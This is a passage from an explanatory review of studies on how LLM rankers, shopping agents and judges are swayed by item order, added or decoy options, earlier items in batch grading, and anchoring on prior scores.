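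They then fitted a formula in which each feature adds a fixed amount to a product's log-odds. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.22 nats, which multiplies the odds against a product in the same column of the bottom row by 3.4. The figures were 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If all eight products were identical, each would have a 12.5% chance without an order effect. The fitted formula gives these chances instead:

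| Model | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | top row, second column: 27% | bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | top row, first column: 37% | bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | top row, third column: 20% | bottom row, second column: 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but the effect of the column differed between them. The top left corner was by far the best place for GPT-4.1, but it gave a product slightly less than an equal share with Claude Sonnet 4, so no single place is best for every agent. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had the same effect as cutting its price by more than half. For GPT-4.1, the same move had a larger effect than adding 0.1 to the product's average rating.

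(The formula assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it can measure order effects but can't reveal set effects.)

When Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain text list of the products and no images, the models still favoured positions near the top, so page layout was not the only cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1.

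*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models on a simpler choice. The agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put one product in the basket, so order here means which page it viewed first, not position in a list. The effect of being viewed first ranged from +93 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano to −54 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With two products, these effects mean that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first one about 96% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 23% of the time. For 30 human participants, the effect was +4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

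### Near-equal candidates

Order should matter most when candidates are close, even if the advantage of a position never changes. Suppose that coming first adds 1 nat to a candidate's log-odds and coming second subtracts 1 nat. If A is clearly better than B, with log-odds of 2 before this adjustment, the model picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 73% when it comes second, so A is the favourite in either order. If A is only slightly better, with log-odds of 0.2, the figures are 77% and 31%, so the order decides which candidate usually wins.

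Cherep and colleagues tested this by making the products more alike. In addition to their original pairs, they tested 50 pairs with equal ratings, then tested those same pairs again with equal prices. The table gives the effect of being viewed first, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
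| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +7.7 | −6.2 | −13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| People | +4.0 | – | – |

The order effect was statistically significant in 4 of the 17 models with the original pairs and in 13 with equal ratings. The comparison between equal ratings and equal prices is better controlled because it uses the same pairs of products. From equal ratings to equal prices, the effect grew in 14 of the 17 models but shrank in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, so how close the products are is not the only factor. A fixed advantage for one position also can't explain why GPT-5 favoured the first product in the original pairs and had no clear preference in the others.

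Swapping two nearly equal candidates may matter little to the person who asked for the ranking, but when the candidates are products, it matters much more to the sellers. If products A and B are equally good and an agent nearly always buys the one it sees first, whoever arranges the page largely decides which seller makes the sale.

### List length and model strength

The evidence on list length is less clear. Bito and colleagues varied it directly, and Llama-3.2-3B favoured late positions at all three lengths. But they always took the candidates that the first recommender ranked highest, so a list of 50 contained weaker candidates than a list of 15, and the closeness of the candidates changed along with the length. The same tau also means more disagreements in a longer list. At a tau of 0.64, two rankings of 15 candidates disagree on about 19 pairs, and two rankings of 50 disagree on about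 220. Gemini Decision 1 ranked 100 passages without a strong order effect, so a long list does not always produce one.

Stronger models tend to depend less on order, but there are many exceptions. In Cherep and colleagues' tests with equal ratings and prices, the effect of order was −5 points for GPT-5, −27 for GPT-5 Mini and −44 for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-4.1 was also more stable than its two smaller versions. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on order almost as much as the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (−47 and −51 points). Size did not predict consistency among the open models that Bito and colleagues tested. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, gave the most consistent rankings on both datasets.

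A new version of a model can also reverse the effect of position. While Allouah and colleagues were working on their paper, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row of products, while the release favoured the top row (the coefficients for the top row were −0.07 and 0.59 nats). Sellers could therefore gain or lose sales because of where their products appeared on the page, even if the products had not changed.

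## Does adding a candidate change how the others compare?

Any new candidate takes some of the probability, or some of the top places, from the others. It causes a set effect only if it also changes the odds between the others. The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the assumption that those odds stay the same.

### Luce's rule and the problem of copies

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a choice rule that satisfies IIA. Each option i has a positive strength v_i, and the probability of choosing it from a set S is its share of the total strength:

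P(i) = v_i / (the sum of v_j over all options j in S)

Suppose A and B each have a strength of 2 and C has a strength of 1. Without C, A and B each have a probability of 0.50. With C, the probabilities are 0.40 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.20 for C. P(A) divided by P(B) is always v_A / v_B, which does not depend on C. The softmax at the end of a language model applies this rule, with exp(score) as the strength.

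The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that Luce's rule handles copies badly. Suppose a second seller also lists product B, the same headphones, as B′. Under the rule, A, B and B′ each have a probability of 1/3, so A falls from 50% to 33% even though the shopper has no new product to choose from.

Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) avoids this. The chooser picks one aspect, such as a price below $90 or a battery life above 35 hours, removes every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. If the shopper starts with price half of the time, A still wins half of the time. In the other half both B and B′ remain, and the shopper picks between them at random. Rajput and colleagues use the copy to tell the two theories apart:

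| | P(A) | P(B) | P(B′) | Shift in log-odds, A against B | Shift in log-odds, A against B and B′ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| Luce's rule | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.69 | 0 |

Elimination by aspects violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) here, and it gives the more sensible answer for a shopper who buys one item. It causes trouble when a program sorts candidates by these probabilities, since A would then rank above B only because B has a twin.

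### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Adding an option that is not a copy can also shift a choice, and researchers distinguish three patterns. In the **similarity effect**, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. Headphones that cost $105 and last 42 hours would take more buyers from B ($100, 40 hours) than from A ($80, 30 hours).

In the **attraction effect**, adding a decoy, such as C ($90, 20 hours), makes people choose A more often. A is called the target and B the competitor.

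In the **compromise effect**, an option gains appeal when a new candidate leaves it between more extreme ones. Adding headphones at $60 with a 20-hour battery puts A in the middle on both price and battery life, which should help A.

Adding an option close to B should help B if the new option is worse in every respect (the attraction effect), and hurt B if neither is clearly better (the similarity effect).

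*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how ranks could produce attraction. A product gets one win for each rival it beats on each attribute. Without C, A beats B on price and B beats A on battery life, so they have one win each. Adding C gives A two more wins, because A beats C on both attributes, but gives B only one more. A rule that makes products with more wins more likely to be chosen will then favour A.

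Such a rule can't produce the compromise effect, however. With headphones at $60, $80 (A) and $100, the cheapest pair has two wins on price and none on battery life, the most expensive has two on battery life and none on price, and A has one on each, so all three have two wins in total. Giving more weight to either attribute lifts one of the extremes above A, so no choice of weights puts A above both.

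The attraction effect also violates regularity, a weaker condition than IIA. Regularity requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing another. Luce's rule and elimination by aspects both satisfy it, so under either one, adding C cannot increase the probability of choosing A.

People do not consistently satisfy IIA. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) strongly rejected it for two widely used datasets of human choices, and *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that people's preferences between texts also violate it. Models that learn from human writing and ratings may well violate it too.

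### One added label

Rajput and colleagues tested IIA with Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing an answer. The options were class labels, not documents, products or people. In a typical task, the model read a bank customer's message and chose its topic, such as a lost card or a failed transfer. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis in advance. They made 299,463 calls to the model in October 2026, which cost about $7.

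For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that had received the most probability in a separate run. The researchers measured the log-odds between A and B with only those two options, then again after adding one of five kinds of label. They used the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, on which A and B had each received at least 5% probability. The table covers two main datasets, one of bank queries and one of general user requests.

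| Added label | Typical size of shift (nats) | Average shift towards A, added label last | Average shift towards A, added label first | Probability it took (bank queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another field | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 0.1% |
| Random, from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Similar to A | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 1.0% |
| Similar to B | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 1.3% |
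| Paraphrase of B | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 10.4% |

The typical size is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared shift, so shifts in opposite directions do not cancel out. It already excludes run-to-run noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats for the same comparisons. In both datasets, all five kinds of label changed the odds by more than noise could explain.

The label from another field was usually a news topic that no reader would apply to a bank query. It received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet it typically shifted the odds between A and B by 0.20 nats or more. The shifts averaged close to zero because some went towards A and others towards B, depending on the text, so subtracting a fixed correction would not remove them.

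A label similar to B took probability from B, which is the similarity effect and the opposite of attraction. By the same effect, labels similar to A should hurt A, but they had no detectable effect in last place and helped A slightly in first place. This may be because related labels help the model recognise the correct one, but Rajput and colleagues did not test that explanation.

For the similar labels and the paraphrase, the shift was larger when the added label came first. A causal mask would produce this pattern, but that explanation is a guess because the researchers did not examine how Jev works internally. The effect was at least as large when they replaced the labels' names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and put each label's text in a description.

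Adding one label seldom changed the model's top choice. Across all the bank queries, the top choice changed in 5 to 6% of cases for the first four kinds of label and in 15% for the paraphrase, compared with 1% between identical calls. On the closely contested queries, it changed in 14 to 16% and 31% of cases, respectively. The effect matters more if a program uses the probabilities, because a shift of 0.3 nats turns a probability of 0.70 into about 0.63 or 0.76.

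Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then divides by the total, shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, so the measurement method does not create a set effect by itself. A small Qwen model that saw all the options in an ordinary prompt shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. Its setup is closer than Jev's to how a language model is used as a reranker. However, it chose correctly between A and B only 55% of the time on these texts, so its large shifts may partly reflect its difficulty telling them apart.

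### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

The paraphrase of B served as the copy in the test of Luce's rule and elimination by aspects. The average probabilities, with the paraphrase in last place, fell between the two predictions:

| | A (correct) | B (wrong) | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Predicted by Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
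| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

A kept almost all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with B, rather than the predicted half. The log-odds between A and B rose by 0.365 nats, roughly half of the predicted 0.69.

The intermediate result may come from the difference in wording, since a paraphrase is not an exact copy. For a quarter of the texts, the paraphrase scored higher than the original label. The result shows that adding a paraphrase can weaken the original label against its rival, but not what an exact duplicate would do. Rajput and colleagues suggest repeating the test with wordings that range from exact duplicates to loosely related labels.

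### Longer lists and separate questions

Rajput and colleagues then extended the list to as many as 255 options. A and B stayed first and second in the list, so an order effect between them can't explain the results. The table shows the typical size of the shift in nats, compared with a list of only A and B.

| Options in the list | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
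| Extra labels unrelated to the task | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Extra labels from the same dataset first | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The shift grew with almost every doubling of the list, but each additional label added less than the ones before it. If 253 unrelated labels each pushed the odds by 0.2 nats in a random direction, independently of one another, they would together shift them by about 3.2 nats (0.2 × √253). The observed shift was 1.02 nats. This result fits poorly with the simplifying assumption in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* that the effects of separate options on a choice add up.

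Long lists of unrelated labels also shifted the odds against the correct label, by 0.31 nats on average at 255 options. At that length, the unrelated labels received 6.8% of the probability, and accuracy over all the texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Labels from the same dataset lowered accuracy less, with no change at 64 options and a drop of about 1.5 points at 255. Adding obviously irrelevant options to make every list the same length can therefore lower accuracy.

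By contrast, separate questions in the same call did not affect each other. The researchers asked Jev to choose between A and B while the call also contained between 1 and 128 unrelated yes/no questions, or a question about A or B. The average probability of A changed by less than 0.0006 in every case. Only options that belong to the same question influence each other, at least in Jev. (Giving each option its own yes/no question removed the set effect but made the answers less accurate.)

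Rajput and colleagues added questions about a single text and left the text unchanged, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues put 20 passages into one request and asked a separate question about each. With 20 passages in the shared text, one passage may still affect how the model processes another, even if the questions are isolated, so the result from Rajput and colleagues does not settle whether the passages influence one another.

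### A weaker applicant

A class label has no price or years of experience, so one label can't be worse than another in every respect, and the Jev study contains no true decoys. An earlier experiment on hiring does. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter and pick one applicant for a job with two equally important qualifications. For a nurse, the applicants had these years of experience:

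| Applicant | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

The decoy is worse than the target on both qualifications but better than the competitor at patient care. The other jobs were full-stack developer, welder, house cleaner, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. For the last two, one qualification was a degree. The researchers averaged the results over all six orders of the applicants. They read the probabilities directly from GPT-3.5 and collected 100 answers per order from GPT-4.

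The researchers defined the attraction effect strictly, as a rise in the target's probability when the decoy joins the list. GPT-3.5 showed it for all six jobs and GPT-4 for five. Such a rise is impossible under Luce's rule, where adding a decoy can only take probability away from the other candidates. These results are averages, and some individual cases were extreme. For one ordering of the nurse candidates, GPT-4's probability of choosing the target went from nearly 0 without the decoy to nearly 1 with it.

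The exception was GPT-4's choice of mechanical engineer, where the target had a PhD, the competitor a bachelor's degree and the decoy a master's degree. When Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy a PhD too, so that it was worse than the target only in experience, the target's probability of being chosen rose significantly.

This result came from a second experiment, which tested decoys with every possible combination of qualifications. A decoy that was worse than only the target helped the target, and one that was worse than only the competitor helped the competitor. Decoys that were worse than both had little effect. For qualifications measured in years, the effect was strongest when the decoy was worse on both of them. For degrees, it was strongest when the decoy and the target had the same degree.

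The maps also showed signs of the compromise effect, mainly in GPT-4. The target's probability rose when the third applicant had 1 year of one qualification and 8 of the other, which made the target, with 3 and 6, the most balanced of the three. Applicants who were better than the target but ineligible because they had no work permit should have had no influence. Yet they also tended to raise the target's probability, though less consistently.

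Irrelevant details could determine whether a decoy worked. When the profiles used "his" or "her", the decoy helped the target in GPT-3.5 only if the decoy and target had the same gender. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average, but its results varied widely between jobs.

Warning the models about decoys did not reliably remove the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov added a long explanation of decoys to the prompt, with an example and advice to compare applicants in pairs and ignore the inferior ones. Neither model's bias changed significantly on average across the six jobs, though six jobs are too few to rule out a moderate average benefit. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists and slightly increased it for the other jobs. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

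Decoys can occur in real hiring without any intent to deceive. An old CV still in the database, for example, can act as a decoy for the applicant's current one because it lists fewer years of experience. The researchers note that applicants could also exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV. But their test used one-line profiles with two qualifications, not full résumés, and the models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old. Repeats on newer models are hard to find, so the result is best read as evidence about those two models, not about current hiring tools.

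### Removing or swapping an answer

Two experiments tested set effects without decoys. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five models rank the four options of 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions. They then removed one option and asked again. They scored how similar the order of the remaining three was, with 100 for an identical order. (Swapping two neighbours in a list of three gives about 67.)

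| Model | A random wrong option removed | Correct option removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66 | 50 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 75 | 56 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 66 |

The scores are lower when the correct option is missing, but this does not prove that the correct option has a stronger influence. Without it, only wrong options remain, and a model's preferences among them may be weak, so almost any disturbance could reorder them. When the correct option stays in the list, it will often keep its place at the top.

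Removing an option also moves the later ones up and may change their labels. Changing only the labels, from letters to numbers or Roman numerals, had a smaller effect, with similarities of 87 to 93. Zhao and colleagues did not report how much the rankings changed between identical calls, so it is uncertain how much changing the set of options affected the rankings in their experiment.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, then replaced C with a different answer, D. This swap avoided the problem of changing positions. The table shows how often the order of A and B reversed.

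| Judge | C or D listed last | C or D listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Here the candidates were whole texts, as in document ranking. The larger figures for first place match the results for similar labels in Jev and are consistent with the causal mask in these Llama models.

The percentages can include justified reversals. If C contains a fact that exposes a mistake in A, the judge has a good reason to rank B higher when C is present. Tripathi and colleagues also don't report how often the order reverses when the same call is repeated, so some reversals may not be due to C. Counting only reversals misses every case in which C moved A and B closer together or further apart without changing their order.

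### An obviously false article

Decoys might also affect how models judge web pages. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, asked nine models and 540 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the credibility of articles about COVID-19 treatments. Each model saw three articles per search query: one correct, one with misinformation (the target), and a third that was either a random article or a decoy with more obvious misinformation. The study tested whether the decoy made the target seem more credible.

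The test measured GPT-4o's average ratings of the target. In one version, the prompt also contained the model's earlier queries and ratings from the same search session.

| Topic | With session history: random article → decoy | Without history: random article → decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.02 → 3.51 | 3.06 → 3.14 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 2.88 → 3.27 | 3.29 → 3.44 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.29 → 3.62 | 3.26 → 3.54 |

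All three increases were statistically significant with session history, but only the one for monoclonal antibodies was significant without it. The history contained earlier decoys and the model's ratings of them, so the larger effect may be partly due to carry-over.

Other models were less consistent. With session history, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the target higher next to the decoy on two topics and lower on the third. Without history, GPT-3.5 rated the target lower next to the decoy on all three. People's average ratings hardly changed on any topic, but some people never opened the decoy.

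The comparison has two weaknesses. The decoy replaced a random article, which was often credible, so the target may have gained because a good article was removed rather than because a bad one was added. Each topic also had only four search queries, with 45 runs per prompt. Rating a few articles many times can make a difference statistically significant without showing that it would hold for other articles.

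### Why the studies disagree about attraction

The Jev and hiring experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they added different kinds of options. Rajput and colleagues rejected attraction for labels similar to B, but those labels were not inferior versions of B. When an added option is merely similar, human choice research also predicts that B will lose probability. Valkanova and Yordanov used applicants who were worse than the target on both qualifications, where attraction should appear. Rajput and colleagues leave tests with true decoys to future work.

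Whether a study finds attraction also depends on its measure. In the earlier headphone example, adding C moved the log-odds towards A by 0.41 nats, although A's own probability fell from 0.50 to 0.48. A study would therefore find attraction here if it used log-odds, but not if it used the target's share. The hiring experiment found attraction using the target's share, which is the stricter measure, so its choice of measure can't explain the positive result.

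A target's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to decoys. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested choices between frying pans, phones, cars and properties, each with a price and a quality rating. An order effect gave an early GPT-3 model, DaVinci, decoy scores of −0.15 and −0.17, which would normally suggest that decoys drove it away from the target. The model nearly always picked the last option in the list. If the options appear in every possible order, a model that always picks the last one chooses the target half of the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17.

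A model's existing preference also limits how much a decoy can change its choices. Itzhak and colleagues found that Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost 100% of the time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make that product more popular. The model's score was −0.18 when the expensive product was the target and +0.20 when the cheaper one was. Researchers who tested only expensive targets would have concluded that Flan-T5 reacts to decoys in the opposite way to people.

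The form of the information may be just as important. A model can easily tell that 2 and 5 years are less than 3 and 6, and in GPT-3.5 even a mismatched pronoun weakened the effect, which suggests that easy comparison strengthens it. In prose, one document is rarely worse than another in every respect. But decoys can affect people even without numbers. Valkanova and Yordanov cite research in which decoys influenced human recruiters who watched applicants on video. They also cite failures to replicate the attraction effect in people, along with a reply that it returns when researchers keep the main features of the original design. None of these studies gave a language model the same candidates once as numbers and once as prose, which would test the role of form directly.

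The effect of a decoy can vary both within a model and between models, even on similar tasks. In the product test, GPT-4 had a decoy score of 0.38 when the more expensive product was the target but only 0.05 when the cheaper one was. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) reports opposite results for two related models told to take on a conscientious personality. Adding a decoy raised GPT-4o's choice of the target from 15% to 38% and lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 34% to 14%. The target's log-odds against the competitor shifted by about +1.3 and −1.2 nats, respectively.

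## Do earlier items shift the scores of later ones in batch grading?

In batch grading, a model scores several items in one prompt, such as exam answers, search passages or grant proposals. This is cheaper because the program sends the instructions only once for the whole batch. Users usually want absolute scores rather than grading on a curve, so the batch prompt that Deng and colleagues wrote for short science answers tells the model to grade each answer independently. But it also asks for a score and a short justification for each item in turn, so the earlier answers and the model's comments on them are still in the input. (If one of those answers contains text designed to manipulate the grader, that is in the input too.)

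Earlier items could shift a later score in either of two directions. With **contrast**, weak predecessors raise a score and strong ones lower it. With **assimilation**, weak predecessors lower a score and strong ones raise it. For an answer that would get 3 out of 5 on its own, the two predictions might look like this:

| | After weak answers | After strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 3.5 | 2.5 |
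| Assimilation | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Contrast and assimilation are both plausible. Contrast would occur if the model used the earlier items as a standard of comparison, and assimilation would occur if it continued the pattern of scores it had already written. The two could also occur together and cancel out, so an average shift of zero would not rule out either one.

### The same passages after good or bad ones

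Chen and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment found mostly contrast, modelled it on an earlier study in which human assessors scored documents more generously after seeing poor ones. They call the effect threshold priming. Their material was ten web search topics with passages that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). For each topic, they repeated the following steps 20 times:

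1. Pick four passages with a human grade of 2 at random. These are the target passages.
2. Make two batches, one with four passages of grade 3 in front of the targets and one with four passages of grade 0 in front of them.
3. Have the model score all eight passages in each batch from 0 to 3.
4. Compare the average scores of the target passages in the two batches.

They also tried longer batches, with either four or eight passages before eight targets. The table shows the averages over the ten topics. A positive difference means the targets scored higher after irrelevant passages, which is contrast.

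| Model | 4 + 4, after relevant passages | 4 + 4, after irrelevant passages | Difference, 4 + 4 | Difference, 4 + 8 | Difference, 8 + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | +0.49 | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | +0.59 | +0.50 | +0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | +0.39 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | +0.39 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

The two GPT models showed strong contrast in every type of batch. For GPT-4, the largest difference was about a quarter of the scale. The effect also depended on the topic. In the longest batches, GPT-3.5 gave passages about the life cycle of fleas an average score of 0.61 after relevant passages and 1.84 after irrelevant ones. Its scores for passages about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation hardly changed.

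The abstract's claim that the effect occurred regardless of model and batch is too strong. In the longest batches, Llama-2-70B showed significant assimilation on five of the ten topics and significant contrast on only two.

Chen and colleagues did not have the models score the target passages alone, so the earlier relevant passages may have lowered the scores, the earlier irrelevant ones may have raised them, or both. GPT-4's scores were closer to the human grade of 2 after irrelevant passages than after relevant ones. The shift could come from the earlier passages themselves or from the scores the model had written for them. Separating the two would require keeping the same passages and changing only their scores.

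### Assigning the model a personality

In a December 2025 follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues tested whether giving the model a personality reduces threshold priming. Psychologists have linked some traits, such as openness, to weaker cognitive biases in people. The researchers wrote prompts for ten personalities, one high and one low on each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared each with a default prompt that assigned no personality.

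The models were GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, and the passages came from newer search collections. (The paper gives the number of topics as 49 in one place and 39 in another.) There were eight settings, combining four batch lengths with target passages that had a human grade of either 1 or 2. The table shows how many of these settings had a smaller difference between the two batches with a personality than with the default prompt.

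| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low neuroticism | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| High openness | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| High agreeableness | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| High conscientiousness | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All ten personalities (out of 80) | 27 | 49 | 60 |

No personality reduced the effect in every setting on all three models. On GPT-3.5, the personalities failed to reduce it in about two thirds of the comparisons. High agreeableness always reduced it on the Llama models but never on GPT-3.5.

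These counts are weak evidence that any personality is useful. A tiny reduction counts as much as a large one, and the paper does not report their sizes. All ten personalities are also compared with the same default result in each setting, so an unusually large default result would make them all look better. Most importantly, the paper does not check accuracy. A personality that made the model give every passage a 2 would eliminate threshold priming, but its scores would be useless.

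### What newer judges do after an acceptance

Li and Ding (2026) provide better evidence on recent models in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. They gave three models the same 30 research proposals in one prompt and asked them to accept or reject each in turn. They repeated this with 200 random orders, so each proposal came after many different ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9) indicates contrast, but part of it could arise without any carry-over. Each batch contains every proposal exactly once, so the proposals that remain after an acceptance are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can explain at most 3.4 points (1/29).

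Li and Ding also fitted a formula that estimates the quality of each proposal separately, which removes this problem:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + effect of earlier verdicts + effect of coming first + leniency in this batch

Accepting one proposal made all three models less likely to accept the next. Only the most recent verdict affected Gemini 2.5 Flash's next decision, while each of the last three affected Claude Haiku 4.5's. GPT-5.4-mini was affected by the most recent verdict and the one three places back. Li and Ding used the fitted formulas to predict how often particular verdicts would follow one another in 100 new batches, and 34 of 36 results fell within the predicted ranges.

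The last term in the formula was large. Although every batch contained the same proposals, the models were more lenient in some batches than in others. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance in a typical batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient, and about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter. The formula doesn't explain these differences.

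Earlier items can also shift later judgments when a model judges items one at a time in a long conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes/no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items. The earlier answers were 90% "yes" in one main condition and 90% "no" in the other. The history shifted the probability of an answer by about 5 percentage points on average, and 5 earlier items had as much influence as 50. The standardized effect was about twice as large for items that the model had answered inconsistently in fresh conversations.

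Temkit describes the shift as assimilation, but the average bias score is negative, which by the paper's definition means a move away from the earlier answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier answers affect later ones, but it can't settle whether the effect is contrast or assimilation. The direction may also differ between models. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that showing judges other agents' answers raised some judges' ratings of an identical answer and lowered others'.

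### An earlier score for the same answer

A score in the prompt can also be for the item being graded, as when a writer revises a rejected answer and the program sends it back to the grader with the old score. People tend to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do the same when shown an earlier score for the same answer, rather than for another item in a batch.

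They used 20 tasks in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, with one fixed answer for each. Eight models scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 4 was the threshold for acceptance. There were three conditions:

- **Baseline:** the prompt contained the task, the answer and the rubric.
- **Revision:** the prompt also stated that the answer was a revision.
- **Anchored:** the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

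The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always too low for acceptance and contained no information about the answer. They did not tell the models this. The table compares the anchored condition with the baseline. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Model | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
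|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though barely so for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score fell by the most points, but its Cohen's d was not the largest, because its scores varied more.

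The number itself may not have caused the whole effect. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt described the answer as a revision, and to 4.36 when it also contained the attempt number and the earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summarization task, however, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test an unrelated number in the same place or an earlier score above 4.

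They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real marketing messages that human reviewers had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On the other 219 messages, showing it a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Warning the model to disregard the earlier result helped on one task but not another. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy on those 219 messages was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. But on the summarization task, the anchor lowered the score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason through each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

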